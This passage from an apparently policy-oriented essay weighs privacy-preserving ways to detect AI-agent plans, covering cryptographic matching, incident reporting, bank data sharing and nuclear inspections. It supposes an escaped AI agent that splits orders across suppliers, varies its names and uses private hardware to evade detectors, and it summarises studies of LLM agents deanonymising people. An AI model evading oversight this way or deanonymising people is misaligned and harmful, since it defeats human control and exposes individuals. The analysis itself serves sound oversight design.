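This argument holds even if privacy is not absolute. Bostrom presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were "truly necessary" to prevent repeated destruction on the scale of whole regions. But it is hard to show that joining everyone's records is necessary while cheaper and less intrusive measures remain untried. If those measures would stop the same plans, *r* is close to zero, and even a high chance of catastrophe would not justify joining the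 records.

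## Can records be matched without being pooled?

A less intrusive option is to compare records while each company keeps its own. A cloud company and a laboratory could find out which customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. Practical cryptographic methods can do this, and they work well when investigators have a narrow question and the companies identify customers in the same way. They are much less suited to open-ended searches for patterns and do not stop a government from asking about its opponents.

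### Why deleting names is not enough

Deleting names before sharing records is simpler, but it can still leave people identifiable. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are enough to identify about 87% of Americans. For a long time, restoring names to written material still took a skilled investigator many hours, which protected most people.

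Language models have made this much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 (67%) and wrongly named 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

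Lermen and colleagues also ran an experiment that was closer to data fusion, because it joined two databases. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One program picked the 100 most similar accounts for each profile, and language models then chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. When the confidence threshold was set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%.

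Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden. Researchers have also tried to identify people from interviews that Anthropic published after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular scientific works, and Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists. Both studies selected interviews in which scientists discussed their research. Across all 1,250 interviews, which covered many professions, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 identifications with verifiable evidence, or about 4%.

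Outside researchers cannot be certain who gave those interviews, so Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had an AI write 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models could identify 15% to 28% without searching the web.

Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Masking names and other named entities with software made little difference, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. A job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone without any names. The subjects all had public profiles, so the results do not show how often this would work on the general population.

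Business records have the same weakness. A laboratory could delete a customer's name from an order, but the date and price might be enough for a bank to find the payment. A government that collected "anonymised" records from both could often put the names back.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method by which two parties learn which entries their lists share and nothing else about each other's entries, except usually how many there are. Suppose the cloud company and the laboratory both record customers' company registration numbers. They could compare them in four steps:

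1. Each party hashes its entries, which means using a public formula to turn each one into a number that looks random. The same entry always gives the same number.
2. Each party raises its numbers to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number.
3. The parties exchange these results, and each raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power, again keeping the remainder.
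4. They compare the final numbers. An entry on both lists gives the same result whichever power comes first.

In symbols, if *h* is the hashed entry, *a* and *b* are the secret powers and *p* is the prime:

*(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a (mod p)*

In a toy example, the prime is 23, the cloud company's secret power is 3 and the laboratory's is 5. A customer they share has the hashed entry 2. The cloud company calculates 2³ = 8 and sends it to the laboratory, which calculates 8⁵ = 32,768, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 16. Meanwhile, the laboratory calculates 2⁵ = 32 and sends the remainder, 9, to the cloud company. The cloud company calculates 9³ = 729, which also leaves 16, so the entries match.

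| Hashed entry | Who has it | After the first power | After the second power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cloud company | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | Laboratory | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | Cloud company only | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | Laboratory only | 13 | 12 |

Hashing alone would not protect the customers. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, for example, so a company could hash all of them and look up the hashes it received. The secret powers prevent this because neither party can calculate the final numbers without the other.

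The toy example is not secure. The laboratory could guess that the 8 it received came from the hashed entry 2, try a few powers and find that the cloud company's secret is 3. It could then test any other customer. With so few possible remainders, different customers would also often produce the same number. Real systems can use primes hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find the secret power on today's computers.

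Even with large numbers, the basic method assumes that both parties use their real customer lists. The laboratory could add its competitors' registration numbers to its list and learn which competitors rent computing from the cloud company.

### Other ways to use hidden records

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to think about such gaps. "Structured transparency" means controlling who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. This is difficult because someone who shares a copy of a record usually loses control of it. The paper divides the solution into five parts, which the table applies to a comparison of cloud and laboratory customers.

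| Part | What it would require | Possible tool |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Neither company sees the other's list | Private set intersection |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out more from the answer than intended | Differential privacy, for totals |
| Input verification | The entries come from genuine records | Digital signatures |
| Output verification | The companies ran the agreed comparison correctly | An audit of the encrypted calculation |
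| Flow governance | Nobody can change the question alone | Keys divided among several bodies |

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate an answer from their combined records while each learns only the answer. Suppose three banks want to know how many payments a company received in total, and the first bank has recorded 4. It splits the 4 into random parts, such as 10, −9 and 3, keeps one and gives one to each of the other banks. The other banks do the same with their counts. Each bank then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. A bank's count stays secret unless the other two cooperate to work it out. In theory, the method can handle any calculation, including a weighted score that combines suspicions from several domains.

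In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without sending their records anywhere. Each bank adjusts a copy of the model using its own customers' data and sends the adjustments to a coordinator, who combines them. The adjustments can sometimes reveal something about the customers to the coordinator. The usual version of federated learning would not connect a customer's payments with the same customer's laboratory orders. The banks would also need past cases to train a detector on, and there are no confirmed cases of AI plans.

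Differential privacy protects people from what an answer reveals. *Analysis of Application Examples of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* gives the example of someone who asks how many boys are in the first 99 rows of a database and then how many are in the first 100. The difference gives away whether the last person is a boy. Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer, so that one person's record has little effect on it. If databases *D* and *D′* differ only in one person's record, then for any set of possible answers *S*:

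*probability of S from D ≤ e^ε × probability of S from D′*

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Repeated questions weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Ten such questions give an ε of 1, so one person's data could make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. *Sharing privacy-sensitive access to neuroimaging and genetics data* explains that an attacker might reconstruct a whole database from the answers to many simple questions, which is why limiting them matters. The analyst learns approximate totals and very little about any one customer. Officials could use those totals to estimate how many innocent start-ups rent computing and then order laboratory work, but not to find the one customer that has a plan.

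### Warrants that reveal only the overlap

The FBI once solved the High Country Bandits' bank robberies by comparing lists without any such protection. It obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and it belonged to one of the robbers. But the FBI also had the numbers of almost 150,000 innocent people. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* objects that the public would have to trust every agent to delete them.

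*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a way to make the same comparison without exposing the other phones. Several agencies share control of the phone records, which start out encrypted with all their keys. This first encryption is randomised, so a number that appears on two lists looks different on each. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a temporary one that always turns the same number into the same code. Once every agency has done this, matching numbers have matching codes, but nobody can read the numbers yet. If there are many more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key to prevent the others from reading any of them. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt only the codes that appear on every list.

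*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that a faster version of its matching protocol compared 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes, down from nearly two hours.

The same method could run the three-flag search in the earlier example. The bank, cloud and laboratory detectors would together produce about 8.1 million flags, and comparing them would take about nine and a half hours if the running time grew in proportion. The agencies would then decrypt about 226 names, seven of them linked to real plans. If the detectors' errors were correlated, the agencies would find about 21,900 matches and could stop before anyone saw a name. So a government can get a short list, the main benefit of joining three domains, without a central database. The method does nothing about the innocent people who remain on the list, or about an AI that has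 learned to avoid one of the detectors.

Segal and colleagues also designed a search that starts from a suspect's phone number and follows calls outward. Telephone companies supply the contacts in encrypted form, and the agencies can then compare this list with others. In a test on data from a Slovakian social network, the program gathered about 27,000 encrypted contacts in under two minutes. The search does not continue through numbers with very many contacts, so it does not link two people just because they call the same pizza restaurant. Similarly, it would not link two copies of an AI agent that shared only a large cloud provider, but it would link copies that paid each other directly.

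### Following contacts while protecting the innocent

The results of a search can expose innocent people even if the police never name them. If the police arrest two strangers one after the other, an observer might guess that a mutual acquaintance led the police from the first to the second.

In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues describe a search that limits what observers can infer. It starts with a known target and investigates that person's contacts, beginning with those who have the most links to confirmed targets. Once it has found every target in that connected group, it scores the remaining population by their links to known targets and uses the scores to look for another group. It adds random noise to the scores at this stage, so an innocent person's contacts have little influence on which target the search finds next.

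The guarantee is a form of differential privacy that covers only innocent people. In the tests, finding *k* separate groups gave an ε of (*k* − 1)/20. An innocent person's contacts could therefore make any result at most 1.16 times as likely when four groups were found, and at most 1.65 times as likely when 11 were found.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes tests with simulated targets on networks of 235,710 film actors and 956,043 researchers. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as a search without noise. It found somewhat fewer than the search without noise when the groups were smaller. When the targets were scattered across many tiny groups, both searches found few of them.

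A single AI agent whose contacts are mostly ordinary businesses resembles that last case. The method also requires pooling, because the agency running the search can see the whole network. It reveals less about innocent people's contacts to outsiders who see the results, but the agency has to investigate more people. Kearns and colleagues assume that the agency can investigate people without anyone noticing, and they concede that these investigations are themselves an intrusion.

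### DNA orders and bank payments

SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit foundation, uses a relative of private set intersection to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Both the orders and the list of hazards need to stay private, because an order may contain trade secrets and a readable list could help an attacker. The supplier's software cuts the order into short pieces, hashes them and raises each result to a random secret power. Several servers, each with part of a key, apply their own secret powers. The supplier's software then removes its own power and checks the result against a database of hazards scrambled with the same key. The supplier can therefore screen an order without revealing it to the servers or receiving the list of hazards.

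Cryptography suits this task because the question is narrow and the same for every customer. Detecting a purchase split among several suppliers would require a second comparison.

Banks have a problem more like detecting a dispersed plan, because money launderers spread payments over accounts at several banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, considers it ineffective for each bank to monitor only its own payments when the pattern extends across a network. In Project Aurora, BIS tested whether banks could analyse payments together. It created synthetic domestic and cross-border payments with laundering patterns hidden among them. It then trained software to recognise those patterns with methods that keep data encrypted during analysis, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*.

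FinTech Global's *BIS Innovation Hub uses AI and data analytics for efficient money laundering detection* reports that BIS concluded this approach was better at detecting laundering networks than the fixed rules that banks mostly use. The result supports the claim that some patterns are visible only across several institutions. But, as in DARPA's later programme, the designers had planted the patterns, so the software's error rates with real customers are unknown. A realistic test for AI plans would be even harder to design. Investigators have studied many real laundering schemes and can plant realistic copies, but they would have to guess what an AI plan looks like.

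### Shared identifiers and open-ended searches

Private set intersection normally requires exact matches. If the bank records a customer as "Smith Ltd" and the laboratory writes "Smith Limited", the hashes will differ and the comparison will miss the customer. If the cloud company and the laboratory each had a 10% chance of recording a customer differently from the bank, the three-flag search would find 5.9 of the 10 plans instead of 7.3. An AI could deliberately cause mismatches by using a different email address with each supplier. A payment reference would be harder to disguise, because the bank and the supplier both record it.

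The re-identification experiments show that language models can match people without a shared identifier. But the models did this by reading what people had written, which these cryptographic methods are supposed to prevent. Running a large model on encrypted text is possible in principle but would take far more computation.

Encryption makes even simple searches take much more computation. In the contact-following tests, the telephone companies' servers used an average of 58 milliseconds of processor time for each encrypted number, or about 2.4 hours for a search that returned 150,000. Without encryption, no search took more than ten seconds of processor time. The large encrypted search still finished in about ten minutes because several machines shared the work, and that is fast enough for a criminal investigation. Looking for an unfamiliar plan in everyone's payments, contracts and messages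 would be a much larger job. Analysts would also want to change their questions as they learned more, and each new answer would reveal more about the people in the records.

### Who chooses the question?

A search can protect privacy well and still serve a bad purpose. Officials could use private set intersection to find the opposition donors who attended a march without learning anything about anyone else. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are morally neutral and that anyone who calls an information flow ideal should have to say whom it is ideal for.

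The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1984, long before these methods were practical. It ruled that federal agents could run a chemical test for cocaine on a suspicious powder without a warrant. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, imagined a device that could instantly detect whether someone was carrying cocaine. It would reveal nothing else about innocent people, but police could still choose to aim it only at certain groups. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that searches of this kind are reasonable only if officials apply them evenhandedly, and that they should lead to arrest only for serious misconduct.

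The designers' main answer is to divide control. In the system for following calls, every agency has to sign each request, and telephone companies ignore requests missing any signature. Each company also keeps a list of the customers whose encrypted numbers it supplied. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government, and want the rules for searching innocent people's data to be public even when the details of an investigation are secret.

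Trask and colleagues add that auditors could check an encrypted search without seeing the records. This would help with what they call the recursive oversight problem, in which a watchdog with full access to the data could misuse it too.

Divided control is much better than a pooled database that one official can search at will. But Segal and colleagues acknowledge that their protection fails if all the agencies work together, and agencies that answer to the same president might. Honest key-holders could also approve a bad search by mistake, because the encryption hides the entries from them too. A list labelled "customers suspected of running an escaped AI" might contain journalists' accounts, and the key-holders could not tell without checking how investigators had compiled it.

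## What would a narrow system look like, and would it stay narrow?

Dividing the keys among several bodies makes a search harder to abuse, but somebody still has to decide when a search may begin and what investigators may ask. A narrow system sets both rules in advance. It starts from a specific warning, leaves most records with the companies that made them, and allows only certain questions about certain customers.

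Banks already share information this way, and in October 2026 the US government began to build a reporting system for AI incidents. Such systems can expose a plan when an AI company or a supplier has noticed part of it, but they do little against a plan nobody has noticed. They are also prone to function creep, which means being used for purposes beyond the one that justified them. The best protection is to store little data, because governments have often found new uses for data they already held.

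### Incident reports from AI developers

An AI company often holds the only transcript of what its agent did, so a duty to report incidents can work without collecting the general public's records. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Its members include national intelligence director Jay Clayton, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

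Within days, the force told AI developers to disclose incidents and repair any harm, and called this a national security duty. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News), which relays an Axios report, mentions no penalty and no way to check compliance. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends around 12 February 2027. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, but Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days later, Clayton said incident reporting was a central priority, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that the force is considering making it compulsory.

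On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders, which is much of what the agent in the four-supplier example does. The practices ask companies to warn affected organisations, share transcripts with them, and send reports to the NSA and to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI.

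The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Hoefer (2026) supports this exclusion in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, because an agent that somebody has tricked is a different problem from one that acts unprompted. The distinction is useful for research, but a laboratory handling a suspicious order needs the warning in both cases, and the developer may take weeks to work out whether the agent was tricked.

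A reporting deadline helps only if the company finds the incident quickly. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its agent's false tip to Philadelphia police, then nine more to tell them. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days. The rule would also need to require developers to search their logs regularly.

California already requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers some kinds of deception by a model, but the false tip would probably not have qualified. The federal definition of a near-miss is much more useful for catching a plan before it does harm.

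### Candour, liability and the choice of recipient

A frank report can help prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company's lawyers might therefore advise reporting as little as possible.

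In November the Super Intelligence Force began to offer incentives, though accounts differ about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a request that agencies limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies will report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for organisations that had reasonable defences but were overwhelmed by AI. Relief for victims is easier to justify, because a developer that escaped liability for its own agent's break-ins would have less reason to prevent them.

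American aviation has a better compromise. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect reports of near-misses while leaving companies liable for harm.

NASA's role works because it neither regulates nor prosecutes pilots. CAISI could play the same role for AI companies, but its independence is in doubt. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to answer informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some argue that being closer to the president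 could bring it more money and attention, but this would also make it a poor place to report an incident that embarrassed him.

Congress could require that reports also go to legislators. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that this might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, although he is unsure. A July 2026 bill, described in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), would require AI companies to report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down.

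For now, companies mostly rely on outside auditors they choose themselves. On 3 December, six signatories of September's voluntary White House accord agreed to hire one by the end of the month, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Banks that share suspicions

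Each incident report comes from one company. If an agent divides its work among several companies, they need a way to compare suspicions, and banks have tried three ways of doing this.

Section 314(b) of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A bank that chooses to take part registers with the Treasury, checks that the other bank has registered, and is then protected from lawsuits over the exchange. The records stay with the banks. Section 314(a) lets investigators send banks the names of suspects, and banks reply only if they find a match. Neither section would let a bank question a cloud company or a laboratory about an AI agent, but a new law could copy their structure.

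Singapore's COSMIC, which opened in April 2024, is more organised. Six large banks use a platform run by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. A bank may share information about a business customer only when the customer shows enough warning signs from an agreed list. The bank can then ask another bank a question, volunteer information or put the customer on a shared watchlist. The platform covers three risks: shell companies, abuse of trade finance, and payments for weapons of mass destruction. The authority can also use the information for its own supervision, so COSMIC, unlike section 314(b), has a central holder of the data.

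The Dutch scheme went much further. In 2020 five banks founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland to search their business customers' combined payments for patterns of money laundering. The banks replaced names with codes before sending the data, but they didn't need to suspect a payment to include it. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to extend joint monitoring would allow mass surveillance by banks. In 2024 the banks began to close the scheme because a new EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, limits such sharing to higher-risk customers and transactions.

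The scheme's end shows that a court or legislature may treat coded records of everybody's payments as surveillance of everybody, even if the system's operators never see a name. It is not evidence that joint monitoring fails to find criminals.

For AI, Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor that is independent of AI developers and of any single country. It would be federated, with several institutions working under shared standards. They would need common definitions of warning signs, so that an "unexpected copy" of an agent meant the same thing to each. Volunteers who verify war footage already divide difficult work in a similar way. Bollinger and colleagues think charitable money could pay for the monitor now, but a monitor funded this way could not compel a cloud company to open its logs. They accept that detecting the most serious cases would also require compulsory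 reporting and rights for outside auditors.

### What nuclear inspectors have found and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best example of all-source analysis with a narrow purpose, because it joins many sources about one kind of material. States that have agreed to its full inspections must declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks that none of it goes into weapons. Inspectors count material, seal containers and take swabs for laboratory analysis. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade information, intelligence from governments and, as Scher notes, the scientific literature.

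The agency has had some successes. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but the agency's chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times. In 2003 swabs from Iran revealed highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared, although the agency later found that much of it had probably arrived on imported equipment. In the same year the agency reported that documents about a supposed Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi weapons programme. The agency was right, which shows that a narrow search can also clear a suspect.

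The agency has also missed entire programmes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a bomb partly at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited to check declared material. The agency did not discover Libya's programme before Libya gave it up in 2003, or Syria's suspected reactor before Israel bombed it in 2007. After missing Iraq's programme, the agency gained wider powers to visit undeclared places, but only in states that accept them. States can also restrict inspections later, as Iran did after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency could then no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

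An AI plan would be much harder to find by inspection. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are rare and difficult to make, have few civilian uses, and leave particles that a laboratory can identify years later. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its working figure for a bomb and aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but millions of ordinary businesses use them, they leave no residue, and a dangerous agent may need only a dozen. The agent in the four-supplier example would also have finished before a monthly inspection.

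The comparison works better for particular supplies. Inspectors could account for the most dangerous DNA sequences or live pathogens in roughly the way they account for plutonium, though DNA, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

### The designs compared

| Design | What triggers sharing | Who holds the data | What may be asked | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident reports | An agent breaks its operator's limits or nearly does | The developer; agencies receive a report | What the agent did, and why | Outside auditors chosen by the developer |
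| Section 314(b) | A bank suspects laundering or terrorist finance | Each bank | Questions about the suspected activity | The Treasury and bank supervisors |
| COSMIC | A customer shows enough listed warning signs | The banks and a central platform | Questions about three kinds of financial crime | Singapore's central bank, which also runs it |
| Dutch joint monitoring (closed) | Nothing; banks sent payments routinely | A company owned by the banks | Any laundering pattern | The banks and the data protection authority |
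| IAEA | A treaty obligation to declare material | The agency | Whether a state has diverted or hidden nuclear material | A board of 35 countries |
| A joined database of everyone's records | Nothing | The government | Any pattern | Whoever the law appoints |

The trigger matters most for innocent people because it determines whose records anyone examines. The Dutch scheme had a narrow purpose but no trigger, so it held payment records for many businesses that nobody suspected.

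### How databases acquire new purposes

Legislators sometimes change a system's purpose by changing the law. The EU set up Eurodac, a fingerprint database, in 2003 to work out which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015, police have been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. SAVE also expanded, from benefit checks to voter rolls, but the justification was an older law.

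A government can also withdraw a promise of secrecy in an emergency. The US Census Bureau had promised to keep people's answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

In Singapore, a general law overrode ministers' promise that the government would use TraceTogether, its COVID-19 contact-tracing system, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could demand the data under the criminal code and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, which was better than no limit but still allowed a use that ministers had ruled out.

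Officials may also break the rules. Germany's Luca app recorded restaurant visits for contact tracing and encrypted them so that neither the restaurant nor the health office could read them alone. In late 2021 police in Mainz wanted witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant. According to the app's makers, the health office got around the split encryption by pretending that there had been an infection, which persuaded the restaurant to unlock its half of the encryption. Police obtained the details of 21 people. Prosecutors later apologised and admitted that there had been no legal basis.

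These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they do not show how often databases are used only for their original purpose. Some of the new uses were also worthwhile, since most people would want police to solve a murder. That makes creep hard to prevent, because each extension can look reasonable. If an AI-safety database could help find a missing child, someone would soon ask to use it for that.

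### Which safeguards would hold?

Purpose limits are necessary but weak on their own, since a legislature can change them. A limit works better if the law also bars other agencies from demanding the data and courts from accepting it as evidence in unrelated cases. Singapore's first promise did not include these protections.

**Independent approval** stops some careless or abusive searches, but the approver usually depends on the applicant for the facts. The US surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. An approver for AI cases would need its own technical expert and access to the original transcript.

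Tamper-evident logs make it hard to hide a search afterwards. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An official who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so an outside body has to keep copies of the latest one. The log would then prove that an official searched for a name, but not that the reason he entered was true.

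Deletion is the strongest safeguard, because a later government cannot misuse records that no longer exist. TraceTogether normally erased contact data after 25 days, which limited what police could get. But deletion can also remove records an investigator needs, since an AI's plan may be discovered months after its first purchase. Letting each supplier keep its own records for a fixed time is a reasonable compromise.

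**Expiry dates** force a legislature to reconsider a power, but they don't always end it. The NSA's authority over telephone records lapsed for good in 2020, whereas collection under Section 702 continued after that section lapsed. Expiry can also end useful sharing. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the 2015 law protecting companies that exchange cyber warnings was due to expire in December 2026. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Companies may be less willing to join without that legal protection.

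Oversight bodies can be very effective, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board showed when it examined the NSA's 12 cases. But in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. A district judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold, and the board still had no quorum at the end of 2025. A new system should not rely on a watchdog whose members the president can remove. One remedy is to make searches stop automatically whenever the watchdog lacks a quorum.

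### The four suppliers under a narrow system

Suppose a law combined the better parts of these designs. Within 24 hours of discovering a control incident or near-miss, an AI company must warn a reporting office and any outsider the agent has dealt with. A supplier may also report an order that meets a published list of warning signs. The office may then ask other companies about that customer, but only with a judge's approval and only for the previous 90 days. It deletes the answers after six months unless an investigation is still open.

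In the four-supplier example, suppose the AI company's monitor notices on the fifth day that the agent has hired someone without being asked. The AI company warns the office and the small company's director, who confirms that nobody wanted a contractor. The director is a victim, so he can hand over his own bank records without a court order. The bank records list the cloud company and the laboratory, and the laboratory has the order it received, so nobody has to search another customer's records.

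The system depends on someone noticing the first sign. Suppose the AI company has a 50% chance of noticing it in time, the laboratory 20%, and the bank and cloud company 5% each. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices in time is 64%. If the agent runs on private hardware, so that no AI company sees its reasoning, the chance falls to 28%. These percentages are guesses, but they show how much a narrow system relies on the AI company's logs.

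| Version of the plan | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent reasons through one AI company that examines its logs | Good chance of discovery, if the report arrives within the fortnight |
| The AI company takes 29 days to send its warning, as OpenAI did with Medicare | Too late; the plan takes two weeks |
| The agent divides its reasoning between two AI companies | Found only if one sees enough to report, or they compare suspicious accounts |
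| The agent uses a different company's name with each supplier | The first warning may lead to only one of the four |
| The agent uses private hardware and places only ordinary orders | Probably missed |

False warnings would still affect innocent people. If one customer in 100,000 triggered a mistaken case each year, 300 million people and companies would produce 3,000 cases, or about eight a day. A small office could handle that many. A joined database would flag only 219 innocent customers in the worked example's best case, but it would search all 300 million.

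The list of warning signs would be the easiest part to widen. If the system missed an attack, officials would want to add whatever the attacker had bought, and a few such additions could make ordinary start-ups reportable. The law could require officials, before adding a sign, to show from past orders how many innocent customers it would have flagged.
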